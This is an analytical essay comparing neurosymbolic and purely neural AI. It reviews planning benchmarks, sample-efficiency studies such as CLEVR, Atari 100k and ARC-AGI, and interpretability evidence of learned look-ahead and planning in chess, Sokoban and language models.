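*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several leading models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 32,767 moves. It reports very high accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because the comment describes its tests as preliminary and appears to be the critique that Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke.

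Still, nobody disputes that the models could write the program. Shojaee and colleagues banned tools because they think standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

An engineer who needs the disks moved has no reason to forbid the model from using code. A model that writes and runs a program is a hybrid in the broad sense, so Marcus can cite both the failure without code and the success with it as support for his view. A defender of deep learning can reply that the network supplied the algorithm without an engineer having to build it in.

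The Tower of Hanoi is too famous to show whether models could do this for an unfamiliar problem. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) offers some evidence from networks trained for the study. These networks could call a search tool while working out the values of linked variables, and they solved problems with 1,000 variables, far more than the problems they were trained on.

### A robot with a planner

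In *The Price Is Not Right* (February 2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that plays the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. One was π0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The other was a hybrid, in which a symbolic planner chooses the moves and small neural networks carry them out. In a third set of runs, they gave π0 a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

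| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Success with three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training, in megajoules | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block game, in kilojoules | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The hybrid used about an eightieth of the energy π0 used for training, and it finished in 34 minutes, while π0 took more than a day and a half. The real gap is larger, because π0's figure covers only the extra training for this task, not the network's original training.

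The three-block result doesn't support Marcus's claim that the study vindicates Apple's paper by showing a new kind of network that copes with small towers but breaks down on larger ones. If π0 moves one block successfully 87% of the time, it should get through seven moves about 38% of the time, close to the 34% it managed. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which managed 95%. Nearly all of the gap could come from how reliably each system moves a single block. Duggan and colleagues say that most failures were errors of movement, such as missed grasps, and π0 scored 0% even when given a perfect plan.

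π0 failed to generalise to four blocks. Its training games all had three blocks, and it appeared to repeat their first moves, taking the top block to the right-hand platform when it belonged in the middle, even when the instruction named the middle.

The two systems also started with different help. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, without written rules of the game, while π0 had 300 longer demonstrations. But a person had labelled the hybrid's demonstrations, which came with a record of which arrangements each move connects. The hybrid also had a ready-made planning program, a formal description of the start and the goal, and a separately trained detector that located the blocks. Its movement networks received only the positions of the blocks that mattered for the current step. π0 received the camera images, its arm's position and the words "Play Towers of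 Hanoi".

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the hybrid's method, gives the rule the hybrid learned for this puzzle: an object x2 may move from x3 to x1 if nothing lies on x1 or x2 and x1 is larger than x2. The rule contains variables, so it applies to four blocks as well as to three, as we would expect from Marcus's argument about variables. The planner had nothing new to learn, and the drop from 95% to 78% probably came mostly from the longer series of movements.

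So the study is good evidence that a hybrid with the right labels can learn a rule-bound task efficiently, but poor evidence that networks can't plan. In a side test, GPT-5 produced a perfect plan from pictures of the start and the goal in 84% of cases, although two much smaller models produced none. Marcus concedes that the Tufts system is purpose-built and says he would prefer one that could work out what each new task needs. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) partly does this. A general-purpose vision model explores and describes the scene, and a tree search then plans under explicit rules, which people still have to supply. The network therefore doesn't have to predict which actions are possible.

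### Planning from a written description

For several years, planning was the standard example of something language models could not do. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues built PlanBench in 2023 to measure how well the models plan. Many of its tasks come from Blocksworld, in which a player rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. These tasks use at most five blocks. GPT-4 and its contemporaries failed most of them, and did far worse when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, which left the logic unchanged.

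Kambhampati's 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning* proposed a remedy in which the language model suggests a plan and a conventional program tests each action against the formal rules. If an action breaks a rule, the program reports the error and the model tries again. Any plan that passes is correct if the rules describe the situation correctly, but the error reports may not help the model find one. GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld tasks this way within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the tasks with disguised words.

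Newer models have improved on the early results. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the researchers used a checking program only to mark the answers. They then replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

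| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Many of the correct plans had hundreds of steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. So a general limit on language models doesn't explain why the models of early 2025 failed at the Tower of Hanoi after 100 moves.

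Every language model still solved fewer tasks when the names were random, so familiar words help them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised four of the eight areas despite the random names, and may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But in the four areas it never recognised, random names reduced its total by only seven tasks. It also performed unevenly, solving all 45 tasks about collecting spanners (Scorpion Maidu solved 30) but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers (Scorpion Maidu solved 31).

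The classical planners still need far less computing power. They run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need clusters of graphics processors. The planners are also still far better at finding the shortest plan rather than just any plan.

### One model or a whole method

A single success can refute the claim that networks are unable to do something, as GPT-5's long plans did, but a single failure proves much less because training the same network differently may remove it. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) started with a robot network of the same general type as π0 that completed 17.3% of the long tasks in a standard simulated test. After further training by trial and error, it completed 97.6%. The tasks differ from the Tufts ones, so this doesn't show that π0 would improve as much, but it gives a reason not to treat 34% as the limit for such networks.

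Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, isolated the effect of the input format by changing it and keeping the rest of the system the same. They trained models on Blocksworld problems with four to seven blocks and tested them on problems with nine to seventeen. When the input had a fixed slot for each block, the models solved none of the larger problems. When it described how the blocks relate to one another, in a form that works for any number of blocks, the best model solved 50%. PlanGPT and Plansformer, two transformers that write out a plan directly, solved none of the larger problems, although they have many times more weights.

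The better models had help from a symbolic program that used the true rules to list the legal moves at each step. Even so, none of them could handle larger delivery tasks, and a specialised transformer beat them 79% to 42% on a task with a robot gripper.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, got much further with a network that keeps a separate list of numbers for each object and passes information between related objects. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned from its own searches. After training on fewer than 30 blocks, it solved tasks with 488 blocks without searching. Marcus says networks can't be relied on to extend what they learn in this way. But the network received an exact symbolic description of the blocks rather than pictures, so engineers had already done part of the work he wants done.

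A classical planner that searches systematically is guaranteed by its design to find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. No test score can provide that guarantee. The search can be slow, however. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, report that the classical planner LAMA needs more than 100 seconds to plan a robot's way through one 15-by-15 maze of movable obstacles. An earlier hybrid reduced this to about 24 seconds by using a network to predict which objects matter and ignoring the others, and their own version reduces planning time by a further 57%. But if the network leaves out an object that the plan needs, the planner can't find a solution until that object is put back.

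## How many examples each approach needs

Suppose a woman passes her driving test at seventeen after 50 hours of lessons. By then she has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and has spent much of that time judging distances and watching how people and vehicles move. Suppose also that a network starts from random weights and learns to drive equally well from 10,000 hours of recordings. It has used 200 times as much data as she has if we count only her lessons, but a tenth as much if we count all her waking hours.

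Evolution complicates the count further, because natural selection had worked on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before she was born, so her brain did not start from random weights. But her genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so she can't have inherited more than 750 megabytes of information through her genes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. By comparison, the weights of a large language model can take up a terabyte.

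Built-in rules can also replace examples. One line of code about red lights may save thousands of pictures, but a count of examples measures only e, the experience in Marcus's formula, and so leaves that line out. Whether the line should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer deciding how many more miles to record can ignore it, because the code already exists. Someone who wants to know which system is the better learner has to include it, along with the driver's childhood and any pretraining, which is training on a large general collection of data before the task.

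### Questions about coloured shapes

The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about simple scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She said a hybrid that uses symbolic techniques needs only 10% as many examples to reach the same accuracy, and still reaches 92% with 1% as many.

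The experiment behind these figures used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with 70,000 training pictures and about 700,000 questions. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built a hybrid that answers questions such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?" One set of networks finds the objects and describes each as a list of numbers. Another network translates the question into a short program that finds the sphere, finds everything behind it, keeps the cubes and counts them. Ordinary code then runs the program.

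The code works with probabilities, which avoids one of Browning and LeCun's objections to hand-made rules. If three objects have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being cubes behind the sphere, the count is 1.8. A small change in how the network describes an object changes the count slightly, so training can use the gradient of the error to adjust the network. The system still has to choose one program outright, and it has to learn that choice by trial and error.

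Mao and colleagues compared the hybrid with MAC and TbD, two neural networks designed for such questions. TbD also learned from correct programs for the training questions.

| System | Accuracy with all the training pictures | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC, with the outlines of the objects | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| TbD, with the outlines of the objects | 99.0% | 55.0% |
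| Hybrid | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The symbolic part adds almost nothing to accuracy when all the data is used, but the hybrid is far ahead with a tenth of it, and giving the networks object outlines hardly helps them. Mao and colleagues attribute this lead to the hybrid's 13 operations, which they had programmed by hand, whereas MAC and TbD had to learn from examples how to count and compare.

The hybrid's object detector also learned from 4,000 extra pictures with a box drawn around every object, and hand-coded rules specified which words name colours, shapes and positions. Training failed unless the examples came in order of difficulty. The main set-up used 5,000 pictures with 20 questions each, which is about 7% of the pictures but 14% as many questions as CLEVR provides. Pretraining on ordinary photographs mattered much less, as leaving it out lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 98.2%.

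The paper therefore confirms Mao's 10% figure, at least for pictures. It reports no test with 1%, so the 92% rests on the interview.

How many examples an earlier hybrid needed depends heavily on what is counted. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, reached 99.8% on CLEVR after supplying the correct program for only 270 questions. But they then trained the system on all the other questions and answers, and its vision networks required 4,000 pictures labelled with every object's shape, colour, material, size and position.

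This hybrid also did badly when the colours changed. Yi and colleagues trained it on scenes in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others, then swapped the colours. Its accuracy fell to 63.9%, below the 78.8% of the best purely neural system in the comparison. The hand-written rules were correct, but they received the wrong shapes because the vision network had learned to tell shapes by their colours. When the team gave the shape detector grey pictures instead, accuracy rose to 98.4%.

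*PTR* (2021) found that the same type of hybrid performed well on a second set of artificial pictures with 10% to 100% of the training data. Real photographs are harder. Mao and colleagues trained their system on more than 63,000 photographs, and it performed about as well as MAC and a simpler network. A programmer can list the operations needed to describe cubes and spheres, but the list for everyday scenes would be much longer. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), which argues for the approach, acknowledges that much of this work relies on a predefined language of operations.

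### Two hours of Atari

Video games make it easier to control how much experience a program gets. The Atari 100k benchmark limits a program to 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. MuZero Reanalyze used about 500 times as many steps.

EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero that kept the tree search, was the first program to exceed typical human scores on this budget. Two years later BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") did the same without tree search, which weakens EfficientZero's result as evidence that search saves data. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, list the techniques that make this possible. BBF uses a larger network than its predecessors and trains on each stored experience many times. It periodically resets part of the network to prevent overfitting, and it is also trained to predict its own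 future internal representations.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tested two ways of enlarging BBF. They scored random play as 0 and an average human as 1, and averaged the middle half of the results so that a few very easy games would not dominate.

| System | Weights | Score | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
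| Five BBF networks that average their estimates | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The scores would probably be higher with more training per step than Feigenbaum and colleagues' budget allowed. Adding weights without adding data made the single network worse. Dividing a similar number of weights among five networks helped, although together the five beat the original BBF in only 15 of the 26 games.

A tree search is therefore not necessary for learning Atari games in two hours, though it may still help. Feigenbaum and colleagues say that EfficientZero V2, a newer program in that family, achieves strong results, but note that learning a model and planning with it often require extra computation and memory.

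These networks start from random weights, whereas the human testers had been looking at moving objects all their lives. Counting that experience, the networks need far less than people do. This is partly because their designers could draw on a decade of other researchers' work on the same games. The benchmark also leaves out games that require long memory or difficult exploration.

### Rules from a smaller map

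A few rules should save the most examples during exploration. In DoorKey, a simple game on a grid, the player has to pick up a key of the right colour, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The player gets no reward until it reaches the square, so a learner that moves at random may try for a very long time before it has anything to learn from.

In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) gave a learner three rules that earlier work had derived from a 5-by-5 map with a single key. One rule suggests picking up a key if it matches the door and the player's hands are empty. The learner treats the rules as advice. Random exploration would choose each of the five possible actions 20% of the time. If the rules suggest one action, the learner chooses it 50% of the time when exploring, and each of the others 12.5%. The rules also raise the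 estimated value of the suggested action, by an amount that shrinks during training.

On an 8-by-8 map with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the learner earned more than twice the reward of DQN, the same method without rules. It also did better on 16-by-16 maps with one or two keys. With four keys on the larger map, every method did badly. The learner did worse when it trusted the rules almost completely than when it trusted them at 80%, because the rules came from an easier version of the task.

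DQN is a weak baseline, since it dates from the mid-2010s and Veronese and colleagues tuned it only on the easier maps. They also supplied predicates such as "key" and "same colour" in advance, and didn't count the experience that produced the rules. Even so, training on the larger maps took between 3 and 10 million steps, or 30 to 100 times the Atari budget. The study is decent evidence that imperfect rules help a simple learner find a rare reward, but it doesn't show that they would improve on a strong modern learner.

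Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, want a system that needs no new examples when its goal changes. It learns from pictures how the world responds to actions, much as MuZero does, but calculates rewards from a few symbols, such as the player's coordinates. To send the player to a different square, the user changes the coordinates in the reward formula, and a tree search plans a route within the learned model. The user has to choose suitable symbols, and the network needs their true values during at least part of its training. Otherwise it may learn a reasoning shortcut, giving the symbols meanings that work only for the first goal.

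### Chollet's measure

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that deals with the accounting problem directly. He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever a system has built in at the start. On a measure that divides skill by priors and experience, AlphaGo Zero would score low for its skill at Go, because it trained on 29 million games and had a tree search built in.

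Nobody can calculate this denominator for a person or a language model, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, meant to hold it roughly constant. The puzzles are new to whoever takes the test, and they assume only basic knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new case.

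The real puzzles use two-dimensional grids of coloured squares. The one below is a simpler puzzle of the same kind, with R, B, Y and P for colours, x for grey and a dot for an empty square.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . x x . x . .` | `R . R R . x . .` |
| Example 2 | `B . x . x x x .` | `B . x . B B B .` |
| Example 3 | `Y . x x x . x x` | `Y . Y Y Y . x x` |
| Test | `P . x x x . x . x x x x` | ? |

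The first example suggests that the first grey block takes the colour of the square at the far left. The second example rules this out, because its first block stays grey. "Paint every block of two or more squares" fits both but fails on the third. "Paint the longest block" fits all three, so the answer is `P . x x x . x . P P P P`.

People find these puzzles manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of an annual competition, two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version. Each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

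### From program search to o3

The best early programs solved ARC puzzles by search. A programmer writes a set of operations, such as "find the blocks", "take the longest" and "recolour". The computer tries combinations of these operations and keeps any that give the right output for every example. With 100 operations, there are a million combinations of three steps and ten billion of five, so searching for long combinations takes too much computation. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, worked this way and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

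Three examples can be enough for such a program because it considers few rules, which is consistent with the sample bound. But a programmer who includes "take the longest" has already supplied part of the answer to the puzzle above.

A very small network can do better. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million weights and no pretraining. It drafts an answer, then uses the same network to revise it repeatedly. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It trained on many recoloured, rotated and shifted copies of each puzzle, which is another way for a designer to build in the knowledge that a rule still holds when colours or orientation change.

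OpenAI's o3, a language model that writes a long chain of thought, relied instead on an enormous amount of pretraining. In December 2024 a preview version scored 75.7% on the first set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. But Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on the second set of puzzles in May 2025.

That gap closed quickly. The commentator Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model from mid-2026, scored above 90% on both versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the annual competition, where systems have to run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

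### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the program needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Thinking time doesn't count, so the formula comes close to measuring sample efficiency within the game.

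When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An average person would therefore score well below 100%, although people solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48%.

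| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at the launch in March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | – |

The November figures for the standard setup appear in two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

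The adapted setup gives the model a better memory through two changes, which OpenAI identified in July while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The standard setup at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which means summarising a long history and continuing from the summary. On the public games, these two changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

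ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same two features in the adapted setup for that model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted setup and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

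Neither feature is a planner, a rule engine or a tree search, so the perfect score is not evidence for hybrids in the usual sense. Marcus could still count the system as a hybrid under his broad definition, but the standard setup would then count as one too.

Hand-built harnesses did much worse on unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness and 0% on one they had not prepared for. Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

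### Symbols the model wrote itself

GPT-6 Astra did use symbols, but it devised them itself. ARC Prize found that the model's notes described the games in a compact code. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command is the colour of a mechanism. Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebraic notation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

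In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. The result is a hybrid, because ordinary code carries out the search. But the network wrote that code after encountering the game, as Browning and LeCun would have hoped, so no engineer had to decide beforehand which operations the network would need.

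With the adapted setup and no such tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It was more sample-efficient than people if we count only experience within the game, but far less so if we include pretraining, which covered more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. ARC Prize does not call the result general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

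### A child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from 100 million words or fewer. The limit is based on an estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

In the first year of the BabyLM contest, which limits training text to roughly the number of words a child encounters, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding. The winner of the second round, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It had no built-in grammar, so its results count against the view that a network needs explicit rules to learn grammar from so little text.

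Learning from fewer words took more computation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between the computation an entry used and its score. Teams in the first two rounds could also train their networks on the same text any number of times, whereas a child hears most sentences only once. The 2025 rules limited this to ten passes through the text.

Children also see and touch the things people talk about, which a word count leaves out. But in the second round, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines. If children learn a lot from seeing what a word refers to, the entrants had not found a way to give a network the same benefit.

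## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network with no external search program might still learn to search in its internal computations, if training rewarded that. Browning and LeCun expect networks to acquire symbol manipulation in this way. It would then be hard to distinguish deep learning alone from a hybrid system. Researchers can look for these abilities by studying a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

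### Reading activations and changing them

In probing, researchers record a network's activations for many inputs and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from those activations, such as the move a chess network will play on its next turn. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so changing the part of the activations that the probe reads may not change what the network does.

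In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations while it is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They may set the activations to zero, add numbers that represent a different plan, or copy in activations from a run on another input (activation patching). Only this kind of test can show that the activations cause the output.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, but the model isn't planning.

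Probing and patching can also give conflicting results on real models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and examined the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at that point. When they patched in activations there from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of 100 attempts. The Qwen and Llama models almost never switched, and relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

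### Look-ahead in a chess network

The network in Leela Chess Zero has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the numbers for one square without editing the others. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this to test whether the network looks ahead when it plays without tree search.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looked ahead might well store something important at h4, because its second move will land there. There would be no special reason to expect this from a network that only recognised promising patterns in the current position.

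Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece removed, and copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original. In a middle layer, doing this for the square where the network's second move would land was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 less relevant squares would have cut it only to about 37%.

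They also found a component that carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of the component's numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe correctly identified the future square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

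These puzzles aren't typical positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the network has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play, so they describe the behaviour as look-ahead rather than search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and handles alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

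This helps explain how networks can play so well without search. But Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a tree search, so it is weak evidence that look-ahead can arise without a symbolic teacher.

The network also doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* works out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter and safer one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in a forced checkmate. The network showed the same signs of look-ahead as in puzzles it solves, and its estimate of the winner favoured the right move in 97% of cases.

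The cause seems to be a bias towards safe play, which suits most positions but is wrong in these. When the researchers shifted the activations away from that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost in this way. The same change raised its score on an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 that it had solved before. With enough tree search, the full engine finds the right moves even without this change.

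### A planner that nobody programmed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no search program and no model of the rules at any stage. The network has a memory and runs through its layers three times before each move. Networks of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which has a built-in tree search.

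The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions form routes when drawn as arrows on the board, and these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the predictions became more accurate, so the network used the extra time to improve its plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions, as one would expect of a search.

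To test whether what a probe detects affects the network's moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the vector that the probe associates with "never" to the network's activations for the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of the first set of levels and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

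Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method in a similar network. Its memory has 96 grids of numbers laid over the board, 59 of which hold future moves. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Small patterns of weights lengthen each route one square at a time. A wall contributes a negative number, which spreads back along the route and erases its last steps. This process, which programmers call backtracking, lets another route take over. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

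Erasing what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Changing the grids directly also steered the player better than earlier probes had. It succeeded 53.2% of the time for the player's own movements, compared with 20.7% for the probes, which had picked up some grids that only correlate with the plan.

This is better evidence than Leela for Browning and LeCun's view, because no search program taught the network. Taufeeque and colleagues also see it as a small example of what safety researchers had predicted, a network that learns to pursue a goal by planning internally. But it plans for only one game, and it has quirks that a textbook search doesn't have. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that lengthen routes,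 which let it keep longer routes stable. A hand-written search routine would need more time on the larger board, but no retuning.

### Planned words and intermediate steps

Language models are harder to study because they do many things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They used it to guess how the model reached an answer, then tested the guess by changing activations in the real model.

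When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento instead. This shows that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, although it also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The same team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the second line end in "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

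Language models do not always plan in this way. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights often identify a rhyme early but seldom shape the line to lead up to it. The same models did plan over a much shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to have "accountant" ready in order to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-weight model usually did this, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Smaller models had weaker versions of such features and usually failed, but they improved when the researchers made those features five times stronger.

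### Roles instead of words

Marcus's argument for symbols depends on variables, which can stand for anything. In 1999 he and colleagues tested infants with patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where the third repeats the second. A learner that has grasped the rule can apply it to new sounds.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of task to Meta's Llama3-70B. The model saw two examples made of random words, such as "lamp fish lamp", and had to complete a third made of other words. It was right 95% of the time. The researchers traced the work to three groups of components:

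1. The first group works out the role of a word, A or B, from which of the other words it matches.
2. The second predicts which role comes next.
3. The third looks up which word has that role in the unfinished example.

To test the first two groups, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word played the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying activations between the prompts moved the model towards the answer the other rule would give, although the word hadn't changed. Disabling a modest number of components from any of the three groups drove the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers instead disabled the least relevant components in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them to get that effect.

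This is very close to what Marcus means by an operation over variables, and nobody had built it in. It is only approximate, because the activations for a role still carry traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues think these traces may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. They interpret their result as evidence against innate symbols and for Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thinking requires symbols of some kind.

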